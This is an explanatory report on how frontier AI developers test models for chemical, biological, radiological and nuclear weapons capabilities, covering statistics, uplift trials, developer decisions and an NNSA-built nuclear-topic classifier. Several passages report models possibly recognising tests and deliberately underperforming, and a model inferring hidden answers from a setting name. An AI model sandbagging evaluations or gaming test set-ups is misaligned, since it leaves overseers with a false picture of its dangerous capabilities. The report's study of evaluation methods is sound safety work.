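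The argument for precaution is that leaving out safeguards a model needs could be far more harmful than adding safeguards it doesn't need. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year if the model is past the threshold. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that it is past the threshold exceeds 5%. A developer doesn't need proof to justify them, and a trial that could supply it may be slow and expensive.

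Precaution also has drawbacks. Biologists and security engineers run into more refusals, and the developer has less reason to find out how capable the model is. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. Outsiders then learn that a model might be past the threshold, but not by how much.

The approach becomes harder to sustain at higher thresholds, where the safeguards are more demanding and the developer has a stronger interest in ruling the capability out. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least the lower of Anthropic's marks on both automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because experts reported that it made over-optimistic plans, rarely had new ideas and made errors that only a specialist would catch. These weaknesses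 matter because CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist. But Anthropic suspected that they were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the experts used than in the finished model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the judgement.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Expert judgement may well be the best evidence available for a threshold of this kind, but the complaint is fair because outsiders can't properly check a conclusion unless they know what result would have reversed it.

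### How much a few attempts can show

Difficult tests are expensive, so assessors may have only a small number of attempts to go on. Suppose a model tries a task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 20 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

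(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 20 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Whether this matters depends on the task. An attacker can often retry a computer exploit easily, whereas a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks and scarce materials.

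| Result | Observed success rate | True rates compatible with it (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | Up to 31% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | Up to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

(The rows without a success give a one-sided upper bound, and the others give a two-sided interval.)

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could thus be one that seldom manages the task or one that usually does. The difference between it and a model with 6 successes may be luck, because their ranges of plausible success rates overlap so much. Anthropic ran each model eight times on its RNA task, which is a small number even with graded scores, though these carry more information than a pass or a fail.

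Trials with people have the same problem. If 5 of 20 novices complete a task with a model's help and 2 of 20 complete it without, the success rate is more than twice as high with the model. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warns that a negative result may reflect a small sample rather than a harmless model. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty, but they do not correct a badly designed test.

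### Why a score can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. A low score may come from a clumsy prompt or a broken tool that an attacker would soon fix, so assessors investigate failures before accepting them as limits of the model. Very different results on similar tasks are one sign of such a problem. The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for techniques people discover after release, or giving the result an expiry date. Even then, assessors who test one model at a time may miss what an attacker could do by combining two models with different strengths.

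Once several models score close to the maximum, a test is saturated and can no longer show which model is better or how far above the threshold they are. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing software exploits, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Part of that score may have come from memory, because the test used flaws that were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from its training and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new test set from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

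Biology assessors use unpublished experiments for the same purpose. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a new OpenAI test based on 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Private question sets protect against leaks, but outsiders can't inspect them, and a test with 21 items has wide error margins.

Answers can also leak through a test's set-up. In a protein test, the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates were correct. OpenAI discovered from the transcripts that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". This was one reason the company retired the test.

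A high score may also reflect knowledge without practical skill. Test writers try to assess practical skill with questions about unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves, but these are still written questions. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work are better evidence. In one such study from 2025, the models often gave novices incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises. Incorrect advice, as well as a lack of hands-on experience, therefore probably held the novices back. Such trials can also overstate the danger, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

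Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and might then behave differently than in ordinary use. In principle, it could deliberately do badly and so appear less capable. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum did not yet see spontaneous underperformance as a significant risk. Developers have since become less comfortable about test recognition in general. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google found much more of this awareness in its new model, and that the effect on the results is unclear.

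Assessors look for deliberate underperformance by checking a model's answers against one another, reading its written reasoning and investigating scores that are surprisingly low for its size and training. They also look at how the model behaves in everyday work. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. None of these checks is conclusive, which is another reason to leave a margin below the threshold.

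### Comparing one developer with another

Scores on SecureBio's virology questions depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reports 55.8% for Astra, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, measured 57.8% on a pre-release version. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, and it ran several tests in the same group on a helpful-only version. These figures therefore don't show which company's model is better at virology. OpenAI also compares its models with roughly the 80th percentile of experts (31%), while Anthropic uses the expert average (22.1%).

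Small changes to a test within one company can matter as much. When Anthropic updated its version of this test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. This reversed the order of the two models, although the company considers the differences too small to be meaningful.

Differences in tool access also make scores hard to compare. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. Developers could remove some of these differences by using the same test sets and scoring rules, which is one reason to share them with each other. They would still have to agree on how much elicitation is enough and which version of the model to test.

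Outside organisations can run the same tests on different developers' models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, launched a monitoring platform in 2025 that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. It publishes capability scores, safety scores and an overall risk index. The safety scores are based on measures such as refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks. Over one year, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but had about the same safety scores.

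A shared measure of this kind works well for spotting trends and identifying developers whose safeguards lag behind, but it can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several of the tests are public question sets, with the problems of leakage and saturation described above, and outsiders seldom have the helpful-only versions that developers use. The index also combines capability with refusals, so a very capable model that refuses reliably may look as safe as a weak one. For example, the GPT and Claude families had steadily low risk indices, and only they scored consistently high for resisting jailbreaks. If someone found a way past their refusals, the index would be a poor guide to the harm these models could do. A 38% rise in the index also doesn't mean that a biological attack has become 38% more likely.

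Comparisons of safeguards can become outdated within weeks because developers adjust their models and filters after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts that SecureBio now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

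## Testing for chemical and biological weapons capabilities

Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real computer network, but they can't ask anyone to build a biological weapon. "You can't test biology end to end," says Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026. Assessors divide a weapons effort into stages, usually planning, acquiring materials, production and delivery, and run tests using harmless stand-ins for the work at each stage.

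An attacker has to get through every stage. If the stages are independent of one another, the chance of completing the whole effort is the product of the chances at each one:

**overall chance = planning × acquisition × production × delivery**

The figures below are invented.

| | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 50% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 0.3% |
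| Model makes planning perfect | 100% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Model makes production four times as likely to succeed | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Model makes every stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 70% | 42% | 7% | 56% | 1.2% |

Perfect planning only doubles the attacker's chances here, because most attempts still fail in production. Testers therefore concentrate on the stage that stops most people. OpenAI assumes that for novices this is laboratory work. Novices lack tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and hard to write down, and they don't know how to find out why an experiment failed. But as the last row of the table shows, modest help at every stage can add up to as much as a breakthrough at one, and a test of a single stage would miss this combined effect.

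| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowledge, and the ability to spot what went wrong in an experiment | Whether a person could use the answer |
| Long computer tasks | What the model can design or analyse by itself | All physical work |
| Planning exercises graded by experts | Whether a plan is coherent from start to finish | Whether the plan would work |
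| On-screen trials with and without a model | How much the model improves people's answers | All physical work |
| Laboratory trials with and without a model | How much the model improves people's practical results | Obtaining materials, avoiding detection, delivery |

### Questions about laboratory work

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and then lists four to ten statements. As OpenAI explains, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

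Under this rule, someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 chance on a question with ten statements. The rule also helps explain why the 36 virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1%. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question fully right only about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

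*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at the time of publication outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialties. The virologists could look things up but couldn't consult colleagues or language models. More recent scores come from the developers' system cards.

| | Score on the virology test |
|---|---|
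| Virologists, average | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% (63.1% with refusals counted as correct) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% |

All of these models score at least twice the experts' average. But Mythos Preview, the oldest of Anthropic's Mythos models, had already reached 57%, and the strongest models' scores have barely risen since. Either the models have stopped improving at this kind of problem or the test can no longer detect the improvement.

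OpenAI uses three other question sets for its High threshold, which concerns help to novices. One has 156 questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, and Astra scored 48.4% against an expert baseline of 36.4%. Another has 108 questions about mistakes in well-known published procedures, and Astra scored 41.4%, below the expert baseline of 54%. It would be surprising if the model understood obscure procedures better than famous ones. The baselines come from two small groups of experts, one of 12 people and one of 19, so the contrast may reflect the tests more than the model.

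OpenAI tests for its Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts with new threats, by having the model predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra fell short of the provisional mark on all four of these tests. On one, predicting how small changes affect the function of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60.

Some tests give the model a computer and several hours. SecureBio had Astra rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another SecureBio test measures whether a model could help a customer avoid the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. In Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 5 produced workable designs for seven of ten targets and Mythos 5 for only two, although the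 company considers Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology. Anthropic doubts that such differences would carry over to a real attempt.

### Plans graded by experts

Planning exercises cover more of the steps toward a weapon than question sets do, but few developers had run controlled ones by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the improvement in the groups with Claude was one reason Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

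Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with several exercises of this kind, described in its June 2026 system card. In one, five teams developed catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic reports that the teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, and lowest in acquisition and production. Reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in all of them.

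Another exercise used a defensive problem as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that a model might replace a rare specialist.

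The evidence is still thin. If specialist training made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two of six places by chance in one exercise out of five. The ranking is therefore consistent with the model having cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but with only six teams, it is also consistent with a modest advantage for specialists and some luck. All six teams had the model, so the only measure of what it added was the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, according to Anthropic.

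For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try to design a weapon on paper. The model contributed much of the design, but the plans had large gaps and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own scientific training to get useful answers. Across the exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, and those who didn't tended to build on them.

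### A trial with real laboratory work

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

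The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the methods and choose materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

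The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This makes it unlikely that these models tripled a novice's chance of completing the sequence, but the trial can't rule out that they doubled or halved it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more novices to finish, 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the success rate they observed without a model, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

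Before the trial, specialists and forecasters with strong track records estimated that 12% of participants would succeed without a model and 27% with one. Four of the 77 participants with a model succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so the 27% estimate was much too high for these models and conditions.

The model group tended to make more partial progress. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy and growing, 68.8% of people succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

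After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a person with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without one, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit, or even a small disadvantage, remains possible. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence.

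Three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to about 2.9, but the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. So the gains don't seem to have multiplied as they do in the last row of the invented table at the start of this section. One likely reason is that the language models were much less useful for assembling DNA than for growing cells. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and participants who used them ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

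Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during its final weeks.

### Do high scores mean real danger?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the companies' chief executives, jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions in biotechnology, which fairly describes the results on tests such as SecureBio's. Researchers disagree about how much those results show about what a person could do in a laboratory.

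The best evidence that novices can use what models know comes from Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio. They had novices solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with or without language models, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with an expert score. The models were from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

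Only ten people did this study's written questions, though each answered many. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how a novice with a model would fare against an expert with one.

The two studies suggest that the main difficulty is using an answer once someone has it. Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Participants with access to models also trusted them somewhat less in the eighth week than in the second.

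Tacit skill may be less of a barrier than experts assumed, with or without a model. Cell culture was supposed to depend on it, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it in eight weeks. People may also get better at using models. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping, so the novices were failing to use some of the help available. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the model, although several tasks depended on what things looked like. But heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users, so more use alone may not close the gap.

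Access to materials is a separate obstacle, and here the sceptics have the stronger case. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. They also let participants do the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified, so nobody had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have none of these advantages, but might have years instead of eight weeks, a team instead of one person, and some relevant training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

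The argument from tacit skill applies least to people who already have that skill. A trained biologist can recognise many of a model's mistakes and carry out its good suggestions, and Anthropic's exercises suggest that such people benefit from recent models. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each of their attempts would be more likely to succeed. The laboratory trial is useful evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn any beginner into a weapons maker, but it is weak evidence about today's models and even weaker evidence about experts.

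Specialists disagree about how soon any of this could lead to an attack. In the Financial Times report, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the on-screen study, says he expects a major disruption involving AI and biology within a year, possibly a real biological attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same report that scientists do not agree on the level of risk, though he thinks neither they nor policymakers are prepared for it. Jasper Götting, who led the work on the virology test, points out that a jump in biological ability is harder to detect than one in cyber ability because detecting it usually requires slow and expensive laboratory experiments. A trial of 2026 models could still be running when 2027 models are already in use.

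### What the developers have concluded

OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this uncertainty by treating the threshold for known weapons as reached, but not the threshold for new ones.

| Date | Model | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached (CB-1) | Not reached (CB-2), with much less certainty than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached (CB-1) | Not reached (CB-2) |
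| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as reached (CB-1) | Not reached (CB-2) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as reached (High) | Not reached (Critical) |

OpenAI has taken this precaution with its leading models since July 2025. Neither company claims to have proved that a novice could build a weapon with its model.

The Mythos 5 decision was the closest. Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". But CB-2 requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was too weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to do that, except perhaps in a few areas.

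Under Anthropic's wording of CB-2, a team that already has its specialist could therefore get substantial help from a model below the threshold. Readers can easily miss this if they look only at whether a model has crossed it. As well as testing against the threshold, Anthropic restricted advanced biology in the general version of the model, Claude Fable 5, and planned to give vetted researchers separate access. It also admitted that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

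Claude Opus 5's results show the limits of the automated tests. It matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of them, but Anthropic considered it the weaker model, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to run a harmless protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 unfinished designs in its first attempt and none in its second, because it spent much of its time checking its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that three runs are very few. Still, an unfinished project is more relevant to CB-2 than a high score on a short test, since a specialist's work on a new weapon would also be long and open-ended.

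*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers worry that the decision depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also estimate that the human competitors in Anthropic's RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Their strongest objection is that no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks was published before release, although Anthropic had arranged such reviews for other dangers. The criticism seems justified. A company that wants to release its model has an interest in the answer, and having a second group of experts review the same evidence would make the judgement easier to trust.

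Until somebody runs a laboratory trial with a recent model, further decisions of this kind will probably continue to depend on expert judgement.

### Why chemistry gets less attention

OpenAI and Anthropic each put chemical and biological weapons in one category, but their tests mostly concern biology. OpenAI gives priority to biology because a biological attack could be more severe, and the eight tests it currently uses to decide the level for the whole category all concern biology. Anthropic's automated tests also concern biology.

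The priority makes sense because a chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so the damage depends on how much of it the attackers can make and spread. Large-scale production depends as much on equipment, quantities and safety as on knowledge. But chemical attacks have a clearer precedent among private groups. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on Tokyo's railways, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times.

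Anthropic relies on people to test for chemical weapons capabilities. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Outside specialists graded their plans. Anthropic reports that the model provided a significant benefit, and rates that benefit as moderate overall. This estimate is rough because the comparison group had only three chemists.

Experienced chemical-defence specialists separately tried the model and rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, above the typical rating from the biologists. They also found errors in its simple arithmetic and molecular notation. The model presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up, and users could tell them apart only by recalculating them. Its plans seemed plausible but did not solve the problems of producing and using a chemical weapon on a large scale.

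Companies publish less about chemistry partly because they have less to publish. Neither company's system cards include a chemical counterpart to the virology test, which has a fixed set of questions and an expert score for comparison. Detailing which chemical tasks a model does well could also help an attacker, though the same is true of biology. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical testing with experts for Opus 5 because it had judged the model weaker overall than Mythos 5. It relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous chemical content. A model with unusual strength in chemistry and ordinary ability in biology could therefore go undetected by both companies' automated tests.

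## Testing for radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities

A university virologist can write a hard question about laboratory work, check the answer and give both to an AI company, but nobody can do the same for nuclear weapons design because the most important details are state secrets. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing and making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. The courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only public sources. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

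A developer whose staff lack security clearances therefore can't lawfully obtain the secret facts it would need for an answer key, and can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Asking an official to check only partly helps, because confirming a correct answer could reveal a secret.

Some developers have cleared staff. In early 2025 OpenAI offered its models to scientists at the US national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear security. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI said researchers with clearances would review the uses and advise on safety. But cleared employees can't share secrets with uncleared colleagues, including those who build the model.

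### Bombs, dirty bombs and their materials

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have done it. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Its ingredients are easier to get because hospitals and factories around the world use radioactive material. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it contained. The radioactive powder inside killed four people and contaminated about 250.

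A radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear one, and much of the cost would come from evacuation and cleanup. Such an attack could plausibly exceed California's $1 billion threshold for property damage while killing or seriously injuring fewer than 50 people.

The barriers matter for testing because a model mainly supplies knowledge. In the invented figures below, "know-how" covers every step except getting the material.

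| | Getting the material | Know-how | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, without a model | 0.001% | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear, with perfect know-how | 0.001% | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Radiological, without a model | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Radiological, with perfect know-how | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Perfect know-how makes the nuclear attack ten times as likely, but the chance remains tiny. It raises the chance of the radiological attack by more in absolute terms, but less than doubles it, because lack of know-how was never the main obstacle. For either attack, an AI model that doubled someone's chance of obtaining the material would double the overall chance. A test limited to weapons physics would not detect that kind of help.

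### Taking the model to the secrets

The best-documented nuclear testing is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It began in April 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to work with the agency in this way. Anthropic gave the agency access to its model because the agency couldn't share nuclear secrets with the company.

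Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff tried to get Claude models to help with harmful uses of nuclear technology, such as developing weapons. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run through February 2025. The tests took place in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in one before.

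Neither Axios nor Anthropic's later account of the project reveals how much the models could help. What Anthropic did publish concerns a safeguard that came out of the testing, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. It works somewhat like an email spam filter. As Anthropic tells it, the two sides built it as follows:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
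2. The agency used what it had learned to draw up a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
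5. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The invented prompts also protected Anthropic's users, since the agency didn't need to read real conversations. The design avoids the answer-key problem because someone can recognise that a user is trying to develop a weapon without knowing whether the model's reply is technically correct. This also means the classifier can't measure capability, since a model that knew nothing about weapons could receive the same alarming questions as one that knew a great deal.

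### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported that it caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. These figures are enough to work out roughly what the test contained. If h is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

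0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

A set of 300 would therefore have about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. The classifier raised no false alarms on those 80, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, by the same 95% calculation used for a model that fails every attempt at a task.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are concerning. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten concerning ones. The same classifier would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80 harmless test prompts. Overall accuracy is even less informative here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be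 right 99.99% of the time.

It's also unclear how independent the test was. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic describes repeated rounds of testing and adjustment but doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts it had held back from that process. If they don't, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

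Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic and found this traffic harder to classify than the test prompts. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A further step, in which another system summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. These prompts were a fairer test than the synthetic ones because they weren't written with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic doesn't report how many the classifier caught or missed.

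The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. They would need the agency's help because a company without security clearance can't check for itself that the warning signs are correct.

A political dispute unrelated to the quality of the nuclear testing has also put the partnership at risk. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

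The government has since expanded its own facilities. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret nuclear data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The agency called it the first authorised across the whole organisation for such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Its stated purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI research programme, rather than to test commercial models for dangers. But such testing also needs a place where nuclear secrets and modern AI software can be used together. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, said it could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. Testers would have to work even faster because developers now release new models every few months.

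### The missing half of CBRN

None of the Forum's six member firms has a threshold specifically for radiological or nuclear weapons. Only Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon cover them, each with a general CBRN threshold.

A general CBRN threshold doesn't guarantee that a company tests for all four kinds of weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) both measure hazardous knowledge for this threshold with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The Nova Premier paper mentions the separation of radioactive substances as one of the topics. Nova 2.0 Lite answered 71% of the chemistry questions correctly, up from Nova Premier's 66%, but a chemistry score, high or low, is weak evidence about nuclear weapons capabilities. Amazon's assessment of Nova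 2.0 Lite also draws on independent uplift studies.

Anthropic also used the broad label for years. The CBRN section of its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 focused on biological threats, according to a summary of Anthropic's tests, and the NNSA tested for nuclear risks separately. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, still included a conclusion on CBRN risks. But that same month Anthropic issued its first risk report under its rewritten policy, and the only weapons the report assessed were chemical and biological.

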